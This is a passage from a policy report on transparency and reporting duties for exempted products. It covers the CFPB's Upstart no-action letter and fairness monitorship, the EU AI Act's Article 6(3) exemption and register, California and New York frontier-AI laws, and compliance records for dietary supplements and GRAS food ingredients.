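These duties suit lending well because they do not rely on complaints. A refused applicant cannot see how the model treated everyone else, so discrimination may be visible only in data on all applicants. But the full plan was confidential, and the Bureau published only a summary.

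### What the Bureau published

In 2019 the CFPB published some test results in a blog post, *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and the average annual interest rate (APR) on its approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23–29% in every race, ethnicity and sex group tested. Applicants with credit scores from 620 to 660 were about twice as likely to be approved. The CFPB also reported that it found no disparities in the tests that needed further analysis under Upstart's compliance plan.

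Upstart did this analysis itself. The Bureau did not replicate it and published highlights that the company had agreed to release. The traditional model was also hypothetical. According to Upstart (2020), the company built such models from its own approximation of the credit score variables used in simple, rules-based lending, plus items such as income and the number of recent credit inquiries. A real bank may well have a better model, in which case the 27% overstates Upstart's advantage over its competitors.

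The results also depend on which applicants are included. In an earlier comparison, from 2016, Upstart's model offered rates 6.8 percentage points lower than a limited model among people who had taken Upstart loans, but 5.6 points lower among all applicants. A higher approval rate is good for borrowers only if they can repay, and readers could not check this because the Bureau's post gave no default rates.

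Upstart's application for the 2020 letter, which the Bureau also published, gave another year of results. Compared with the traditional model, Upstart's model approved 27% more consumers at APRs 3.57 percentage points lower in 2018, and 44% more at APRs 4.79 points lower in 2019. If the 2018 figures and the Bureau's 16% come from the same comparison, they imply an average APR of roughly 22% under the traditional model and 19% under Upstart's. All of these figures come from Upstart, which also built the baseline.

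### How the letter ended

By 2020 Upstart had released nine major versions of its model in six years. On 13 April 2022 it told the Bureau that it intended to add a significant number of new variables. The Bureau asked for more time to review them. As Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues Order Terminating Upstart No-Action Letter* (2022) recounts, Upstart then asked to shorten the letter's term so it could make the changes promptly. The Bureau treated this as a request to end the letter and ended it on 8 June.

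Upstart said that it needed to keep its risk models accurate during a period of significant economic change, and that the Bureau was moving away from special arrangements with single companies. In its termination order, the Bureau wrote that the public could mistake the letter for a finding that the model was lawful, although the Bureau had never done the analysis needed to reach one. To keep the letter in force responsibly, it would have had to monitor the model more rigorously.

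Upstart and the Bureau seem to have understood the duty differently. Under the 2020 letter, Upstart had to notify the Bureau of changes, and the published text did not mention approval or set a waiting period. But the letter protected only the model described in the application, so a much-changed model might have fallen outside it. CFPB (2022) referred to "review and approval", and in its 2025 policy the Bureau wrote that Upstart was supposed to apply for a modification. The Bureau also complained in that policy of "bait-and-switch" tactics by firms that negotiated terms and then changed their products. If it had Upstart in mind, the charge seems harsh, because the company gave notice before making the changes and gave up its protection instead of waiting. A better letter would have set a deadline for the Bureau's response.

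When Upstart first asked for a letter, lenders had made about 80,000 loans through its platform since 2014. In 2021 alone they made 1.3 million, worth $11.8 billion. Upstart said it would keep testing its model for fairness after June 2022, but it no longer had a letter requiring it to send the Bureau the results.

### The independent monitor

In December 2020, the month after the Bureau renewed the letter, Upstart signed an agreement with two advocacy organisations, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. Nonprofit groups had raised concerns about Upstart's use of educational data. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the law firm Relman Colfax would act as a neutral monitor and test whether the model had an adverse impact on any protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory alternative could keep the model's predictive power.

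Relman Colfax's second report, in November 2021, found statistically and practically significant approval disparities for Black applicants compared with non-Hispanic white applicants. The firm did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness, and wrote that the finding alone did not prove a violation. But its method required it to look for a fairer model when it found such a disparity.

The monitor's other findings were more favorable to the company. It found no quantitative evidence that any variable in the model acted as a close proxy for a protected characteristic, as a postcode might for race. It also found no pricing disparities, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024).

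In September 2022 the monitor, Relman Colfax, described an alternative model that would probably have been viable and would have caused fewer disparities for Black applicants. It could not recommend the alternative because Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so it recommended that Upstart apply the same method to its current and future models. Within a few months, both the Bureau and the monitor had struggled to review a model before it changed.

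The main disagreement was over accuracy. Lenders may reject a fairer model that fails to meet their legitimate needs, so someone has to decide how close its performance must be to the existing model's. The monitor, Relman Colfax, argued that any estimate of a model's performance is uncertain and that the comparison should allow for this. If the existing model scored 0.700 on some measure of accuracy and the fairer one 0.698, but either score could move by 0.005 with a different sample of borrowers, the gap would be too small to show that the existing model is better. Upstart objected that the monitor's alternative would reduce accuracy unacceptably. Upstart said an alternative of its own could substantially narrow the disparities, but the monitor did not validate that claim. The parties were still at an impasse when the final report appeared in March 2024.

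The monitor's statistical point seems right, since no two models will score exactly the same, but it leaves open how much real accuracy a lender should give up for a given reduction in disparity. A small loss of accuracy could cost a lender a lot of money across a million loans, and could also lead to more people getting loans they can't repay.

### Which one told the public more?

The monitor found disparities in data from the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022, when the Bureau's letter was still in force. American Banker's *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reported this alongside the Bureau's reassuring 2019 statement. The two do not necessarily conflict, because the model had changed in the meantime and the tests measured different things. Upstart's tests for the Bureau first checked whether its model produced greater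 disparities than the traditional model did, while the monitor directly compared Black and white applicants under Upstart's model.

An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose a traditional model approves 40 of every 100 white applicants and 20 of every 100 Black applicants, and a new model approves 50 and 25. Approval rates rise by a quarter for both groups, but Black applicants are still approved half as often as white applicants. A test of whether the ratio has worsened would find no change, while a test of whether the groups fare differently would find a large gap under either model.

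| | Reports to the Bureau | Relman Colfax monitorship |
|---|---|---|
| Why Upstart took part | To get and keep the letter | An agreement with advocacy groups |
| Who did the analysis | Upstart | The monitor, with data from Upstart |
| Main comparison | Upstart's model with a hypothetical traditional one | Black and other protected applicants with the rest |
| What the public saw | A blog post, the letters and the applications | Four reports, including the unresolved dispute |
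| Power over the company | The Bureau could end the letter | The monitor could only recommend |

The public learned more from the monitorship than from Upstart's reports to the Bureau, mainly because someone other than Upstart did the work and the arrangement included publication. The monitor lacked formal power, but Upstart adopted nearly all of its recommendations. The Bureau may have learned a lot from three years of quarterly data, but outsiders can't tell. A monitorship like this is hard to rely on as a general solution, since it depended on advocates willing to press one prominent company and on that company's agreement.

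### The Bureau's policy since 2022

The Bureau let its 2019 policy on no-action letters expire on 30 September 2022. According to ICBA's *CFPB Ending No-Action Letter, Sandbox Policies* (2022), the Bureau concluded that the policy had not advanced innovation that benefits consumers and had fallen short on transparency and public participation. CFPB's *Granted applications* shows that by then the Bureau had granted letters to several other organisations, including Bank of America and J.P. Morgan Chase.

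The January 2025 replacement, with its public docket for applications, drew on the Upstart case in other ways. The Bureau would not give only one firm a letter on a given topic, and it would invite competitors to apply. It had concluded that Upstart became a market leader after getting a letter that rivals with similar models lacked, and that outsiders had taken the letter as an endorsement. Firms could not mention a letter in their marketing. The Bureau had found evidence that Payactiv, a paycheck advance company with a related sandbox approval, was using its approval to imply that the Bureau endorsed its product.

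Under the 2025 policy, a letter would also lapse if the firm materially changed its product, unless the Bureau approved a modification. This would have kept firms from extending their protection to unreviewed models. But at Upstart's pace of a major version every eight months, a two-year letter might have needed about three modifications. Unless the Bureau reviewed these quickly, the letters would have been of little use to AI lenders.

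The Bureau withdrew the policy four months later, which left little time to see how it worked. In the withdrawal notice, CFPB (2025) objected to guidance that burdened companies without formal rulemaking. That reason fits the no-action policy poorly, since its conditions applied only to firms that asked for relief. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the Bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, saying that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". No replacement appears to have followed, so as of December 2026 there are no published terms on which a lender could seek a letter or know what it would have to report. The Bureau could still issue letters case by case, and the 2025 policy had noted that it could give this kind of help outside the policy.

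Lenders may also have less reason to ask for no-action letters. The Bureau issued a final rule on 1 May 2026 about disparate impact and two other subjects under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to take effect in July, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026). If the rule makes disparate-impact cases less likely, it removes much of the risk that made Upstart willing to hand over its test results. Upstart may also soon have a different supervisor, because it received conditional approval in July 2026 to set up a national bank, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Receives Conditional OCC Approval for Bank Charter* (2026). Federal examiners regularly examine national banks but normally keep their findings confidential.

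Securities regulators' letters are less suited to such duties. The law firm Manatt notes that only Upstart could rely on its letter from the Bureau, whereas other firms may rely on traditional letters from the SEC's staff. The SEC's approach spreads the benefit more fairly than the Bureau's did in 2017, but a firm that relies on another firm's letter need not identify itself, so the regulator may not know which firms should be reporting. SEC staff could fix this by requiring any firm that relies on a letter to send the agency a short notice.

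### Reasons for a refusal

Neither letter excused Upstart or its partner lenders from sending refused applicants an adverse action notice, the statement of reasons that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires. The 2020 letter covered only the bans on discrimination and on discouraging applicants, along with related claims of unfair practices. The 2017 letter referred to the Act more broadly, but it depended on Upstart's promises, which included continuing to send the notices.

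Regulation B, the Act's implementing rule, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to Assas (2022), in *Fintech Legal Report*, the Bureau confirmed in a 2022 circular that these requirements apply to AI underwriting.

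The duty to provide these notices is still in force because it comes from the statute and the regulation, which the Bureau cannot repeal by withdrawing guidance. The Bureau's May 2026 rule covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programmes, which serve particular disadvantaged groups. It does not cover the notices.

Giving reasons for a denial can be difficult with a model like Upstart's, which used more than 800 variables in 2020. The company told the Bureau in 2017 that its model processed variables only in combination, so evaluating each one separately would not reflect its decisions. A denial notice must still name a few reasons. If it cites a short employment history, the applicant may decide to reapply in a year. But she cannot learn from the notice that the model approves Black applicants less often than white ones. The monitor needed access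 to everyone's applications to find that.

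## What remains when the law itself exempts an AI system?

Upstart and Doctronic had to ask for relief, so officials could attach conditions. Firms that rely on a legislative exemption usually decide for themselves whether they qualify, so a transparency duty survives only if the legislature wrote it into the law. Congress's exclusion for health software includes no duty to register or report. The EU did better in the AI Act, which requires a company that takes its own system out of the high-risk rules to record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to abolish the registration requirement, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept it.

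### How Article 6(3) works

The AI Act classes some systems as high-risk because they are regulated products that need an outside check before sale, or safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because their intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

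Article 6(3) applies only to the uses in Annex III. It lets a provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name, exempt a system that does not pose a significant risk of harm. According to the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the provider must show that it intends the system to do at least one of four things:

1. perform a narrow procedural task;
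2. improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
4. prepare for an assessment that is relevant to one of the listed uses.

In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which cover these conditions. The examples include software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for, or that finds the legal provisions an official needs for a benefits decision. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, and it warns that providers cannot exempt a system just by adding a human reviewer.

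A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her health, reliability or performance at work.

None of the four conditions depends on how often a system is wrong. The Act lists detecting duplicate documents as an example of a narrow procedural task. If a program mistakes the applications of two women called Maria Silva for duplicates and discards one, the woman whose application was discarded loses her chance, just as she would if a model had given her a low score. The European Commission accepts that a system can qualify "despite the fact that certain risks might remain".

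### One CV tool through the test

Suppose a small Swedish company sells employers a tool called SortCV. The tool converts CVs to a common format, removes exact duplicates, files each application under the job the applicant named, and records her highest degree in a standard category. A recruiter then reads every application.

The company first checks Annex III, which includes AI for recruitment, so SortCV is high-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it. The company then checks whether SortCV meets one of the conditions for exemption. The draft guidelines treat filing documents into fixed folders as a narrow procedural task, and sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory work, so SortCV meets two conditions and needs only one. Profiling applicants would rule out the exemption, but SortCV does not do this. It processes personal data automatically, but it only copies facts from the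 CV and does not judge the applicant. Finally, if the company designed SortCV to feed a ranking program, the Commission would assess the two together and the exemption would fail.

SortCV is exempt, but its customers soon ask for more features:

| Added feature | Still exempt? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Flags incomplete forms so that applicants can finish them | Yes | It is a narrow procedural task |
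| Labels CVs "useful" or "less useful" | No | The label is a value judgement that affects the assessment |
| Searches CVs for the experience a recruiter specifies and produces a shortlist | No | The shortlist affects who gets considered |
| Scores each applicant's fit, leaving the decision to a recruiter | No | The score influences the decision, even with a human in charge |
| Rates applicants' reliability from gaps in their work history | No | It profiles people, so no condition can help |

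Customers would pay most for the features that end the exemption, so the company has a reason to describe a score as a way of sorting. The Act limits this a little because a system's intended purpose includes what the provider promises in its sales material. A brochure that offers to find "your top five candidates" would weaken the company's claim to the exemption.

### What the public can read

Before SortCV goes on sale, the company must write down its assessment. Under the draft guidelines, the assessment should cover the tool's purpose, why it falls within a high-risk area, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile people. The company keeps this document and must give it to national authorities on request.

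The company must also register itself and the tool under Article 49(2). Annex VIII of the Act lists what the entry contains. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deleted two of the nine items.

| Item | SortCV's entry |
|---|---|
| Provider | The company's name, address and contact details |
| Anyone who files on the provider's behalf | None |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | None |
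| Name of the system | SortCV, with a reference that identifies it |
| Intended purpose | Converting, filing and categorising job applications |
| Condition claimed | Narrow procedural task; preparatory task |
| Status | On the market |
| Summary of the reasons for the exemption | Deleted in 2026 |
| Countries where the system is available | Deleted in 2026 |

An employer could use this entry to check a salesman's claim that SortCV is exempt, as the Commission encourages buyers to do. A researcher could count how many recruitment tools claim each condition. The entry is much less useful to a job applicant because it does not name the employers that use SortCV. The high-risk rules would have required those employers to notify her and given her a right to an explanation of some decisions. Without those rules, she would have to rely on data protection law, which still applies. The exemption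 also removes the provider's duty to report serious incidents, so nobody has to report the error that made Maria Silva's application fail.

National authorities can use the register to choose which exemptions to check. If they find that a provider misclassified a system to escape the high-risk rules, they can fine the provider. The penalty for not registering an exempted system is less clear, because the Act's main list of fines covers providers' duties for high-risk systems and leaves most other breaches to national law. For systems overseen by the Commission's AI Office, the amended Act lets the Office fine a provider for breaking any applicable provision. These systems include many whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and those that form part of very large online platforms.

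### The fight over the register

To reduce costs, the Commission's 2025 proposal would have dropped the public entry but kept the written assessment. Exempted systems are supposed to pose little risk, and each form takes some staff time. A register full of harmless file converters might also hide the few entries that deserve attention.

In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection bodies, recommended keeping registration because removing it would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption when they should not.

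The data protection bodies had the better argument. A provider has to write its assessment anyway, so copying a few facts from it into a form should cost little. If that took three hours at €60 an hour (both figures are invented), it would cost €180 per system, ignoring later updates. The real cost would have to be many times higher to matter much to a company that sells recruitment software across Europe.

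Registering exempted systems also makes missing entries informative. High-risk systems have to appear in the database too, apart from some special cases. So once the rules apply, anyone who finds a new recruitment tool on the market with no entry has grounds to suspect a breach. If exempted systems did not have to register, a missing entry could mean that the provider had exempted its tool. A dishonest provider could still register a false claim, but only publicly and under its own name.

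In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed to restore the registration duty with a shorter form. Parliament approved the law on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. In the preamble to the final text, Parliament and the Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

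Their simplification is harder to defend. The deleted summary of reasons would have been the most useful item for anyone who wanted to challenge an exemption, and the provider has to write those reasons down anyway. Readers of SortCV's entry will see the claim of a "preparatory task" but not the company's reasons for it. Deleting the list of countries will make it harder for national authorities to find the systems sold in their own markets. It saves little work for a provider that sells in one country, though keeping the list up to date could be a nuisance for one that sells in twenty.

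### What applies before the high-risk rules start

Nobody has to register SortCV yet. The amending law delayed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay covers Article 6, including the exemption and the duty to document it. Article 49 is not delayed, but it applies to providers that have exempted a system under Article 6(3), so the duty to register will probably have no practical effect until December 2027.

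Some providers may avoid the Act's high-risk requirements altogether, because it exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to Parliament and the Council, selling a single unit in time is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. If SortCV's maker released a version with candidate scoring in November 2027, it could keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk requirements. It probably would not need to register that version either, because the duty to register applies before a system goes on the market. This gives companies a reason to release products early and to avoid describing later updates as significant. The exemption is more limited for systems intended for public authorities, because their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

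Other parts of the Act already apply:

- Since February 2025 the Act has banned certain practices, including most uses of AI to infer emotions at work.
- Since 2 August 2026 providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules that day.
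- On the same date the rules on general-purpose AI models became enforceable, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) describes.
- Since 2 December 2026 AI systems that were already generating synthetic images, audio, video or text before August have had to mark their output as artificial. New bans on AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on the same day.

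So a company that supplies employers with a chatbot for screening applicants has to design it so that applicants know it is AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. SortCV does not talk to applicants, and until December 2027 the Act requires almost no disclosure about it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments from the opposite direction. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU mostly gave itself more time. She is right at least about registration, where the duty is nearly the same as before but starts 16 months later.

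### The Act's other exemptions

Some of the other exempted systems must meet nearly all of the Act's requirements, while the Act requires no record of others.

| Exemption | What the Act still requires | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems built and used only for scientific research | Nothing | Nobody |
| Development and testing before release | Nothing in the laboratory; for high-risk systems tested in real conditions, registration, incident reports and usually informed consent | Authorities, and the people who take part in the test |
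| Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Nothing | Nobody |
| Open-source systems | The high-risk rules, the bans and the transparency rules for systems such as chatbots, where they apply | The same audiences as for other systems |
| High-risk systems already on the market | No high-risk duties until a significant design change, or until August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities | Nobody under the high-risk rules |
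| Annex III systems for policing, migration and border control that claim Article 6(3) | The written assessment and a short register entry | The Commission and certain national authorities |

The military exemption applies only if the system's purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security. If a defence contractor sells the same image recognition software to a city police force, the Act applies to the police version. The research exemption has a similar limit. A university that builds a grading tool for an experiment is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it uses the tool to grade students.

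The open-source exemption may contain a gap. The Act does not apply to openly licensed systems unless the provider releases them as high-risk systems, or they fall under the bans or the transparency rules. An open-source version of SortCV would fall under none of these exceptions, because its provider would have concluded that it was not high-risk. On a literal reading, the provider would not have to document that conclusion or register the tool. The Commission could close the gap in its final guidelines by stating that an open-source provider has to document and register its claim under Article 6(3) like any other provider.

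Providers of open-source general-purpose models have clearer duties. They do not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires for other general-purpose models, unless their model poses systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the content they used for training and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

Entries in the closed part of the register, for policing and migration, include the provider, the name of the system and its purpose, but not the condition under which the provider claims an exemption. An official who opens an entry for a tool that sorts asylum files would have to request the assessment to find out why it is exempt. The risk that criminals might try to evade a system is a good reason not to publish its details, but a weaker reason to withhold the grounds for its exemption from the authorities. The EU could also publish the number of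 closed entries in each area without telling criminals anything useful.

### Thresholds in California and New York

Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its use. Coverage under the main US state laws on advanced AI depends on the size of the model and of the company that built it, so those laws would not cover any version of SortCV.

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people.

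New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different threshold, based on how much a company had spent on computing to train its models. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law largely follows California's definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Developer | California | New York, as amended |
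|---|---|---|
| No model above 10²⁶ operations | None of the law's duties | None of the law's duties |
| A model above the threshold, revenue of $500 million or less | A basic public report with each new frontier model; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| A model above the threshold, revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus a published safety framework, summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and regular reports to the state on risks from internal use | A similar framework and reports, plus a filing with a new state office |

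A developer below the revenue threshold still has to publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. It also has to report critical incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. It does not have to publish a safety plan or the results of its risk assessments.

This is a sensible way to scale duties, because smaller developers must still report incidents, which is cheap but important. The computing threshold already excludes most small firms. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 28 million chip-hours and cost about $56 million. A company that can spend that much can probably afford the paperwork.

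California's enforcement is weaker for the middle tier. SB 53's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. A start-up whose model injured someone would therefore have a reason to stay silent, since a report could bring bad publicity and not reporting would bring no fine under the law.

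The public may not see the incident reports either. Companies send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, which can keep them confidential but must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may find it hard to make these summaries both informative and anonymous.

### Will federal law replace the state duties?

No federal law had displaced these state duties by early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override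 conflicting state laws.

A proceeding on whether to adopt a standard is still far from adopting one. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and it is doubtful that the FCC could override one on AI developers, because Congress gave it authority over communications. In October 2026, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law and that a court fight over Colorado's AI law was under way.

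The most detailed attempt in Congress came in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had drafted a House bill that would pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the pre-emption covers laws related to AI development, which makes SB 53 and the RAISE Act obvious targets. State rules on how hospitals or employers use AI would be more likely to survive, though lawyers would argue about where development ends and use begins.

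In return, the bill would require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An auditor can check a company's claims, whereas SB 53 relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. For the largest developers, the bill might be an improvement if the public could read the audit findings. Smaller frontier developers could end up with fewer duties. If the freeze covered SB 53 and only the biggest companies were audited, a start-up with a very large model would no longer have to report incidents to California and would not be audited either.

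House Democrats rejected the draft within hours despite Trahan's role, Tech Times reports, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Like the SANDBOX Act, these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January.

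Democratic gains in the November midterms have again changed the prospects for AI regulation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The effect on exempted systems would depend on the details of that standard. A federal law that copied California's top tier and pre-empted the rest would leave smaller frontier developers with no disclosure duties, unless Congress also copied the basic report and the duty to report incidents.

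## Did disclosure conditions work for exempted products outside AI?

Most of the AI duties described so far are too new to have a compliance record. But US law has long let companies sell certain products without premarket review if they disclose something. Five of these older exemptions, covering supplements, food ingredients, antibody tests, securities and spaceflight, have records that give some idea of which conditions firms obey.

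### Dietary supplements

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets manufacturers sell vitamins, herbs and similar products without submitting them to the FDA for safety testing or approval. The label may say that a product "supports immunity", which the law calls a structure/function claim, but not that it treats or prevents a disease. A manufacturer that makes a structure/function claim must have evidence that it is true, notify the FDA within 30 days of first selling the product with the claim, and print a disclaimer on the label. The disclaimer must state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to treat, cure or prevent any disease.

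The best test of these duties is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Dietary Supplements* (2012). Investigators bought 127 supplements marketed for weight loss or immune support, about half from shops in five large cities and the rest online, and read the labels. They then asked the FDA for the matching notices and the manufacturers for their evidence.

Nine of the 127 labels, or 7%, lacked the disclaimer. The FDA could find the notices for only 21 products, and 17 of those left out required information. Eleven quoted claims that did not match the label, and only 12 attested that the company had evidence for its claims.

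The figure of 21 is not a compliance rate, because some manufacturers may have sent notices that nobody could find. The FDA kept scanned letters in a format that staff could not search by keyword, filed the paper copies by date, and had a scanning backlog of almost a year, so it could not tell which manufacturers had failed to notify it. The investigators also could not check the 30-day deadline, since the rules did not require a company to say when it had started selling the product.

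The law does not require manufacturers to show their evidence to anyone, and the FDA cannot compel them to. When the investigators asked, companies sent 1,624 documents for 72 of 119 supplements, including a 30-year-old handwritten college term paper. Of these documents, 557 were studies in humans, and none of those studies met all of the FDA's recommendations for reliable evidence.

Nutraceuticals World's *Structure/Function Claims Fail to Meet Federal Requirements* (2012) reports the industry's objection that 127 products out of an estimated 29,000 was too small a sample. But a random sample of 127 with nine failures would put the true rate between about 4% and 13%, which is precise enough to be useful. The real limitation is that the sample could not be random, because the law gives the FDA no complete list of supplements to draw from. The inspector general therefore did not generalise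 beyond the products it had bought. Another trade group said it was concerned by the FDA's apparent failure to act against "easily visible and clearly illegal" problems (Nutritional Outlook's *CRN Responds to Dietary Supplement Reports from Health and Human Services*).

Congress added a fourth duty in 2006. Since December 2007, a company that receives a report of a serious adverse event, such as a death or a hospital stay, has had to pass it to the FDA within 15 business days. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the FDA received 948 reports on supplements from January to October 2008, up from 298 in the same months of 2007. Companies filed 596 of the 948 because the law required it. The other 352 were only slightly more than the 2007 total, so the new duty accounts for nearly all of the increase.

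Annual adverse event reports for dietary supplements rose from 1,119 in 2008 to 2,480 in 2011, according to *Adverse Event Reports Associated With Dietary Supplements Increase, But Remain Underreported* (2013), an article from the testing company ConsumerLab.com. A later GAO audit put the four-year total at 6,307, with 71% coming from industry under the legal duty to report.

It is harder to say how much harm still went unreported. The most cited estimate is the FDA's own, reported by GAO in 2009, of more than 50,000 adverse events a year from supplements. The 1,119 reports in 2008 equal about 2% of that. This is roughly the share of all harm that officials heard about, but it greatly understates how well companies complied, because the 50,000 includes mild and moderate events, which nobody has to report.

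Two other comparisons avoid some of this difficulty. Between 2008 and 2010, US poison centres took 4,863 calls about supplements, roughly 1,000 more than the number of reports the FDA received (Psychiatric News' *FDA Said to Miss Adverse Events Caused by Dietary Supplements*). The centres generally did not share data from these calls, and the FDA office concerned, which had about $400,000 a year for tracking adverse events, said it could not afford to buy it. A 2015 study by Andrew Geller and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* estimated that supplements send about 23,000 people a year to emergency departments, and that about 2,150 of them are hospitalised. Manufacturers can report only the events they hear about, and most of those patients probably never told them.

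Some supplement companies had received reports of adverse events and had not passed them on to the FDA. FDA officials told the trade press that a few firms had called to say they had 400 or 500 case reports they would like to submit (HBW Insight's *Supplement Adverse Event Reports Grow, But FDA Says 'Serious' Intel Is Short*). Four hundred reports would be about a sixth of all the supplement reports the FDA received in 2011. In 2012, the head of the FDA's supplement division said he was "aghast" at the industry's compliance with event reporting and manufacturing rules (RAPS's *Separate OIG Reports Uncover Systemic Problems*, 2012).

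The evidence from supplements applies well to software that a firm itself judges to be exempt, except that patients usually know which supplement they took but may not know which software advised their doctor.

### Food ingredients that makers declare safe

Since 1958 a company that adds a new substance to food has needed the FDA's approval, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe for that use. The exemption formally requires the same reasonable certainty of no harm as approval does, and the safety data must be public. But the company decides for itself whether the substance meets this standard, and notifying the FDA is voluntary. GAO's *Food Safety* (2010) pointed out that a company could reach this conclusion without the FDA's approval or even its knowledge. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) found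 that the agency had since dealt with only a few of the audit's criticisms.

Companies that use food substances exempted as generally recognized as safe have no duty to notify the FDA, so there is no compliance to measure. The share of substances they notify it about voluntarily can be roughly estimated. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the economic analysis behind a rule the agency proposed in August 2026, counts 1,309 notices filed between 1998 and March 2025 and assumes that another 1,000 to 3,000 substances are in use without one. On those numbers, companies notified the FDA of between 30% and 57% of the substances. The range relies on a 2011 estimate based partly on interviews with the food industry, and it excludes 1,740 flavourings that a trade association's expert panel had judged safe.

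Officials do not know what the missing substances are, which foods contain them or who makes them. NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026) reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said at a press conference that the FDA could not tell how many ingredients were in the food supply, with figures ranging from 4,000 to 12,000.

The FDA had finished with 1,215 of the notices that companies filed voluntarily. It had no questions in 961 cases and found the safety case insufficient in 23, and in 231 the company asked it to stop evaluating. So about one notice in five ended without a "no questions" response, though companies may have withdrawn some of the 231 only to collect more data and file again. It would be surprising if firms that never filed a notice had done better.

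The FDA's main example of what it missed is tara flour, a protein made from the seeds of a South American tree. In 2022 the delivery company Daily Harvest put it in a lentil product, then recalled the product after about 400 reports of illness, including liver damage. The FDA asked for records showing that the company had judged the flour to be safe and received none. The agency concluded in April 2024, nearly two years after the recall, that tara flour was an unapproved additive. William Marler, a lawyer who represented 339 of the people who fell ill, recounts this history in *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (Marler Blog, 2026).

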